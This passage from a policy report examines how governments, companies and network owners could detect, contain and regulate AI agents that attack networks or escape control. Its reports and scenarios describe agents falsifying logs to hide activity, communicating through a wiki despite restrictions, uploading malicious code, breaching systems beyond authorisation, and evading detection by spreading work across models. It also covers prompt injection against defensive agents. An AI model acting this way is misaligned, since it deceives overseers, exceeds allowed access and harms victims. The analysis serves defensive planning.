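| Defend | Make networks harder to break into | Network owners |
| Detect | Notice and identify attacking agents | Network owners, AI companies and cloud companies |
| Disrupt | Stop the agents and impose costs on whoever runs them | AI companies, cloud companies and the police |

A head start, such as the five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, makes networks safer only if their owners use the time to fix their systems.

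Mittelsteadt and colleagues want detection to become the priority, because nobody can remove an intruder or shut down its servers without first noticing it. They also argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in the British simulation, and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each one. The attacker then gets through unnoticed about 52% of the time. If the chance of noticing each step rises to 10%, the attacker gets through unnoticed only about 3% of the time. This assumes that every step is equally likely to be noticed, independently of the others. Noticing an attack also helps only if somebody acts before it is over.

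Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be harder to detect than conventional attackers. Agents may vary their behaviour, look like legitimate AI tools already on the network, and spread their work over several models and companies so that no single model or company has enough information to recognise an attack. They could also attack many industries at once, while most warning systems cover only one industry or country. The researchers accept that almost nothing is known about how such agents behave, so these claims are mostly forecasts.

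Proposed defenses include decoy systems, known as honeypots, that would attract attacking agents so that researchers could study them. A new international exchange would combine warnings from AI companies, cloud companies and others. Agents would also present identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure, so that operators could check where each agent came from.

If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, agents without them would stand out, including those of criminals, who are unlikely to identify their agents honestly. Identifiers could help more with rogue agents, because their developers have no reason to hide whose agents they are. If Hugging Face had been able to recognise OpenAI's agents, it could have called the company immediately, and OpenAI might not have needed nine days to make the connection. But an agent working through a stolen account or someone else's machine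 might still arrive without its identifier, so identifiers would probably have helped with only part of that attack.

### Basic precautions and faster containment

Britain's NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and US officials largely agree. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to many incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the software lets attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more ways in, but doesn't change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

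CISA recommends familiar precautions. It urges organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates promptly, starting with those for the most dangerous flaws. It also recommends giving every account the minimum access it needs and using login checks that a fake website can't capture. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) adds that CISA's alert, written with Canada's cyber agency, recommends keeping logs where attackers can't tamper with them and watching for sudden bursts of activity.

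Basic precautions that stop nearly all attacks still let more through as the number of attacks grows. If they stop 98% of attempts, 100 attempts produce two break-ins, but 1,000 produce 20. An organisation that faces ten times as many attacks needs defences that fail a tenth as often to keep break-ins from increasing. The NCSC could also only count attacks it knew about, and the ones that got past good defences may be the hardest to notice.

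To contain intrusions faster, organisations should authorise containment in advance, according to CISA (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The night operator would then know which systems to disconnect and would not have to wait for a manager. The FBI makes the same point in its Countershift programme, announced on December 1, according to Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

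How much authority to give in advance depends on the system. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the extra damage an intruder would do while staff waited for approval, and *c* the cost of disconnecting the system. Staff should disconnect it immediately if

*q* × *L* > *c*

If one alarm in 20 at a water company is real, and an hour's wait would let a real intruder do $1 million more damage, then waiting an hour costs an average of $50,000 per alarm. The night operator should disconnect the billing computers straight away if that costs $5,000, but shouldn't stop the pumps if that would cost $500,000. For the pumps, the company needs another plan, such as switching to manual control.

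Many small organisations lack the expertise to work this out. Harry Thomas, of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may also have to decide what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to fund regional teams of responders and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. Both work for companies that could gain from such spending, but the problem they describe is real, because advance authority is of little use to a rural hospital if nobody is watching its alerts overnight.

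### AI as a defensive tool

AI can help defenders with the same tasks that it speeds up for attackers. The largest known attempt is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show how many of them people would have found anyway, or how many the software's owners fixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

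Other evidence suggests that AI has become better at finding flaws. In 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws flooded the programmes that pay for bug reports. By 2026 that problem seemed to have gone. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, still received many AI-written reports, but they were getting more reports of genuine vulnerabilities than before AI.

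Finding a software flaw helps defenders only if the owner of the affected system fixes it. A large software company can issue an update within days, but a hospital may not be able to take a scanner out of use to install it. Once the update is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. AI-assisted discovery could therefore leave organisations that are slow to update worse off for a while, even as it makes the best-run ones safer.

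Defensive agents can also endanger their own users. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, tested popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on checking outside software for security problems, a task their makers often advertise. They showed that an attacker could use an agent to run malicious commands on its user's computer. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent this.

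AI Now concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, because current language models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from the material they read. It doubts that human approval would help much, since people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

The demonstration is good evidence that these agents are unsafe when they can run commands on an important machine. The ban is harder to justify, because some models have become much better at resisting planted instructions, although none is immune, and a defender who gives up AI still has to face attackers who use it. A better rule would be to separate reading from acting. An agent could examine suspicious software on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and gets wiped afterwards, and a person or a simpler program could check its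 findings before anyone relied on them. AI Now would still object if those findings informed a critical decision. A misleading report could leave a dangerous flaw in place, but that is a much smaller danger than giving the attacker control of the machine.

The same caution applies to the AI systems that Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend for sorting security alerts. Such a system could save a small team many hours by ranking thousands of alerts, but it should not be able to delete them or switch off other defences.

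Several of the security executives Zurier interviewed disagreed about how much defenders should rely on AI. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security wants the government to fund defensive automation, because organisations can't counter autonomous attacks simply by hiring more people. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warns against adding defensive AI to "a broken foundation". Each recommends roughly what their company sells. Fixing the foundation first, as Guccione suggests, is safer for most organisations, because an AI monitor can't make up for a password that an attacker already has.

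### What victims need from developers

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, because most of the ten practices protect outsiders only indirectly, by making an escape less likely or shorter. The eighth practice is coordination with affected parties, but a developer can't do this if it fails to detect the incident. Developers can also ignore all ten practices without penalty, and victims have no say in how the test was run.

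In fairness, the guidance was meant for developers, and preventing an attack helps victims more than responding promptly after one. Victims can also use the ordinary advice on cyber incidents, but that advice assumes they can't get the intruder's records. After a control incident, a cooperative developer may have a nearly complete log of what the agent did.

A useful notice would list the systems the agent entered, what it copied or changed, and any accounts or files it left behind that another attacker could use. The last item is urgent because an agent in the British test left accounts that later agents found and used. The developer should also say where the stolen data is now and offer to delete it under the victim's supervision. A company told only that "our agent may have accessed your systems" would have to rebuild everything to be safe.

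Victims of human attackers using AI are worse off, because nobody is likely to send them a log. CISA's alert might have helped them look for similar intrusions, but according to ThreatRoundup it contained no technical traces or details of individual incidents. Thomas told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act.

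## How governments can prepare and respond

A government can order a company on its own territory to test a model, report a break-in or switch off a machine. It has much less power over a foreign developer, and hardly any over an unidentified person who has already downloaded a model. The available measures therefore differ mainly in which of these actors they can affect.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Once anyone can download the weights |
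|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers that the government can compel | Too late to prevent release, though tests can still warn people |
| Compulsory incident reports | Companies that know what their agents did | People running private copies have little reason to report |
| Emergency plans and a named responder | Victims, whatever the cause | Still useful |
| Bans on government use | Agencies and their suppliers | Protects agencies as users, but not from attackers who use the model |
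| Public evaluations | Anyone choosing a model or defending against it | Still useful, and testers can keep their copy |
| Controls on chips and remote access | Developers that need many advanced chips | May slow the next model but can't recall this one |
| Limits on distillation | Developers that train on a closed model's answers | Can't remove what the model has already learned |

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the ministers' government had backed, to launch cyberattacks. The ministers had some leverage over that developer, but lost it when an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards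 appeared. The exercise concerned misuse, but officials would have the same problem with a rogue agent running on a downloaded model.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | January 1, 2026 | In force, for developers of the largest models |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | Binding law; the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply |
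| State bans on DeepSeek | From January 2025 | Binding on state agencies |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | December 2025 | Binding on the department, with exceptions |
| US remote-access rule | November 19, 2026 | In force as an interim final rule, which officials may still revise |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4, 2026 | A task force announced by the president |
| China's controls on 23 AI technologies | October 16, 2026 | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime |
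| Australia's response to the Medicare breach | November 2026 | Planned |

The Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is the hardest of these to assess. The Washington Examiner reported the announcement in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). A presidential task force can make agencies work together but can't give them powers that Congress has not granted.

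### Why the reporting laws could miss the next incident

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

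The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why AEI concluded that the law would not have required a report. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified logs, so a regulator could try to use that clause, but the company would have ample grounds to dispute that it applies.

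The European rules fit such a case better. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Meta refused to sign the code, but most other leading American developers accepted it. However, the law governs models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage, so a company could dispute whether the duty applied.

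California's SB 53 and the EU rules do little for governments elsewhere. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Even a prompt report under either law would have gone to Californian or EU authorities, not to the Australian government. A duty to notify the affected country would have helped Australia more than a shorter reporting deadline in California.

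Voluntary disclosure has left gaps too. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) notes that more cases involving OpenAI's agents surfaced in September, after the company published its technical report on Hugging Face. In one, agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. In another, they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

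*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), had already advised governments to consider mandatory reporting. It also recommended disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. These could help when staff notice a problem that never reaches the company's leaders, as happened with the message board at OpenAI.

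### Bans, chips and copying

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and other states followed. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research. These bans are reasonable for the hosted app, which sends data to China. They are harder to apply to an American supplier's coding tool that runs on a Chinese model, because the agency may not know which model the tool uses. To enforce a ban, an agency has to make suppliers disclose the models they use.

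A ban also protects the government only from the risks of using the banned models itself. The hackers who copied the Tajik defence ministry's documents used mostly DeepSeek models, and banning DeepSeek from the ministry's own offices would not have made it any safer from them.

Chip controls reach further because they can slow developers that the US government can't otherwise command. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. The US remote-access rule now requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say the Chinese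 developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented overseas chips entirely.

Such a delay would give defenders more time to fix their systems before the next model, but it would do nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. This means the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. Chip controls therefore work much better against a developer than against a criminal or a rogue agent.

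Limits on distillation aim to stop developers from training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could exceed. A company therefore has to look for connections between accounts as well as check each account's volume. The limits also have no effect on a model that has already learned from the answers and is available to download.

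China's draft controls could affect open weights more directly. They cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology already released as open source is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

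The draft seems designed to let most open releases continue. But it would give the Chinese government a legal means, which the US government lacks, to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks open weights are the main danger therefore has a strong reason to want China's cooperation, even if they distrust its government.

### The "Red Lines" recommendations

The *Red Lines* report from CNAS makes six proposals for dealing with Chinese models:

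1. The Commerce Department would publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.
2. CISA would issue alerts about these systems and set up a centre through which organisations could share information on AI threats.
3. The Commerce Department would write security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.
4. The Department of Energy would test Chinese models in a classified programme under the Genesis Mission, its AI project for science.
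5. The State Department would meet a core group of allies every month to share information and coordinate action.
6. The Commerce Department would report on China's AI industry twice a year.

The six measures are nearly all about gathering information. None would take a model out of circulation, so they would cost much less than chip controls and would still work after a model's weights had been downloaded. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months after the models were released.

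The 72-hour deadline is the most debatable part. Three days is long enough to run standard hacking and hijacking tests, but not to search properly for a backdoor, and a clean result from rushed testing might reassure people too much. A quick warning about what the model can do, followed by a full assessment, would avoid this. American and British testers took the first of these steps when they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3.

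The Commerce Department put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025. If export blacklists count as sanctions, CNAS overstates its complaint that no Chinese AI developer has faced US government sanctions of any kind since 2024. Z.ai still went on to release GLM-5.3, which suggests that blacklisting a company does little to stop it from publishing models.

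### Planning for an agent that nobody can switch off

The US government has accepted in principle that it needs emergency plans for AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response procedures, including "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to an incident. CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation but said it left open questions about implementation and authorities. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) describes two projects that NIST planned to start with. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would cover harm from misuse and malfunction, particularly to national security and public safety.

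RAND's exercises show why governments need such plans in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of one scenario, in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it had spread so widely. That last judgement depends heavily on the scenario, which began after the agents had spread, so it is little evidence of whether they could be stopped earlier.

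What could a government do if it was already too late? Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone:

- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area;
- a shutdown of the global internet;
- specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI.

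According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the RAND study found none of the three options reliable. Each was highly uncertain, very hard to carry out and likely to cause severe collateral damage, so a government might cause a catastrophe and still not get rid of the AI.

Those results are a good argument for acting earlier, when less destructive measures could still work. A May 2026 paper, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to match the response to the danger. It covers only loss of control in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, and sorts responses into three classes:

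| Class | What responders restrict | Likely cost of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Parts of networks, cloud regions or groups of data centres | Severe disruption to the economy and supply chains |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions of people |

A government should move up a class only when the expected harm from the AI is roughly as large as the harm the response would cause. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher calls for extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

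The method also depends on the type of incident. When AI systems get out of hand because they interact too fast, as trading programs can in a market crash, the best response is an automatic circuit breaker that separates them and resets easily. When a system resists control, officials should escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they verify that the danger is gone.

Circuit breakers are cheap to prepare but can trip by mistake. Suppose one wrongly halts a country's financial agents twice a year, costing $100 million each time. The breaker would be worth having only if it prevented a $20 billion disaster at least once a century.

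The two types could be difficult to tell apart. OpenAI's agents worked around obstacles as an adversary would, but much of the trouble came from a shared message board that let them coordinate. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and admits that it also lacks a discussion of international coordination. These gaps are serious because an agent spread across several countries would be beyond any one government's reach.

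The paper's most practical proposals concern resilience. Engineers could fit power plants with emergency shutdowns that people control physically and no software can override. Governments could also prepare food, medicine and backup power for a long outage, which would help in other disasters such as hurricanes. Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one, and might even deter an AI from attempting a takeover. The deterrence claim is speculative, because nobody knows whether an AI would respond to the threat of a shutdown.

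### One incident from first report to recovery

In a case drawn largely from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and takes payments it describes as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A hospital might then ask the FBI about a strange invoice, while a power company reports an intruder to CISA.

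Neither caller knows that an AI agent is involved. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) warned in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities. SB 53 probably wouldn't help, because the firm never trained a frontier model and the company that did can't see what the agent is doing. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Someone has to notice that the two reports are connected, and a body that pools information from agencies and companies would be well placed to do so.

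Once investigators have linked the reports, which agency would lead the response is unclear. The 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents made the FBI responsible for pursuing the attacker, what is now CISA for helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence support. That division suits an attack with a human culprit, but a rogue agent is a product that needs switching off, and its owner may not have meant any harm. *Who is in charge of cyber incidence response in the homeland*, from the US Army War College, argues that a successful response depends on a lead agency, which can change with the type of event. Nobody has publicly settled which agency would lead against a rogue agent, and the new Super Intelligence Force adds another candidate.

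Officials also need to decide whether they are facing a national emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the European exercises, participants without agreed triggers spent their time debating what was happening instead of responding to it.

The agent's machines are all in one building, and the firm could turn it off in minutes, but the firm's logs look normal, so it may not believe the accusation. The model's developer has no control over the firm's copy. The data centre's operator could disconnect the machines but may refuse to cut off a paying customer without a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic option when companies won't act voluntarily.

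Forcing network companies to isolate the building would be harder, because officials would have to reach every company that connects it, and missing a single route could leave it online. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of wired networks during a war or the threat of one, and a misbehaving commercial agent does not amount to either.

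The remaining option is to cut the electricity supply, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Even if they could, backup generators might keep the machines running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. Cutting the power would also not stop any copies of the agent running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

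Even if the court order works and the machines are taken offline, the AI may be contained but not neutralised. Gruetzemacher makes this distinction because reconnecting the machines too early could restart the incident. Responders would have to find the accounts the agent created at hundreds of organisations, look for copies, and bring systems back in a restricted "safe mode" first. A hospital will want its systems back long before investigators have finished. It is unclear who could order it to wait, or who would declare the danger over.

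Victims can then recover in fairly ordinary ways, by restoring their data, changing their passwords and trying to get their money back from the firm. If the firm goes bankrupt, they will probably bear most of the cost themselves.

### The dispute over new powers

The proposals in the December commentary from CNAS would fill some of these gaps. EconoTimes reports that under these proposals, Congress would give CAISSI, the NIST testing centre called CAISI until 2026, the legal authority and money to evaluate models, including open-weight ones, and their safeguards before release. The FBI would set up a unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI. The Commerce Department and private companies would identify computing resources around the world that a self-replicating AI could use. NIST would write standards for verifying human customers, which the Commerce and Treasury departments would impose on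 services that agents often use.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would go further on testing. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying.

The FBI unit is the easiest of these to justify because it mostly needs staff and a clear job. Both callers in the invented case could have taken their reports to it. The unit would still need a court order to shut down somebody else's machines.

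Critics doubt that the whole effort deserves the money. In October, AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophic attack and briefing members of Congress on it. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, says this repeats a pattern that has failed in cyber policy for thirty years, in which experts present catastrophe as inevitable and the press treats their scenario as evidence. Lawson is right that a rehearsal isn't evidence of a threat. But a plan can be worth having even if the forecast behind it is poor, particularly when it also covers ordinary failures. The security experts Johnson interviewed, who reject the apocalyptic forecasts, also want stronger controls. Spending is hardest to justify on measures that would be useful only against a superintelligent AI.

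Researchers who work with open models worry that if the NIST centre could delay any open-weight release, a university might wait months for permission to publish a harmless model. A threshold based on capability or training cost would exempt nearly all such work, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem. Chinese developers can publish without asking any US agency, so compulsory testing could leave American researchers relying on Chinese models even more than they do now.

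Identity checks raise the most serious privacy problem. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, shows why they are needed. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that just 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. But a badly configured database also exposed tens of thousands of email addresses and the agents' private messages. If the service had held passport scans, it could have leaked those too. A separate verifier could make the checks less intrusive by confirming to the service that a customer is a real person and releasing the name only under a court order. The checks would still miss anyone using a stolen account, as the suspected ShinyHunters members did.

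The objection to mandatory testing with the most political support is that it would hurt the US in its competition with China. President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026), though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Two weeks of testing would use up about 15% of a three-month lead over the best open-weight model. If the developer kept working on its next model during testing, the loss wouldn't grow with each release. Six months of testing would wipe out the lead, so a law should give the testers a deadline.

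The prospects for a broad federal law were poor even before that speech. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited hopes for most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts answered well before the incidents of 2026, so they might be more supportive now.

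Finally, a government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one to punish a company or a foreign country. Restricted access also gives AI companies power. By limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic decided who could use the model to protect their software. In June it admitted another 150 organisations in 15 countries, which left out most countries.

The danger from governments is already real. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive, in force in early July, that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and in practice disabled both models for every customer. At least some foreign access had returned by July 25, when Britain's AISI was testing Mythos 5.

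Officials could control access to AI models without giving NIST's testing centre any new powers, so refusing to pass a testing law wouldn't stop them. A law would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does if it set a time limit, required them to publish their reasons, let companies appeal to a court and covered export-control orders.
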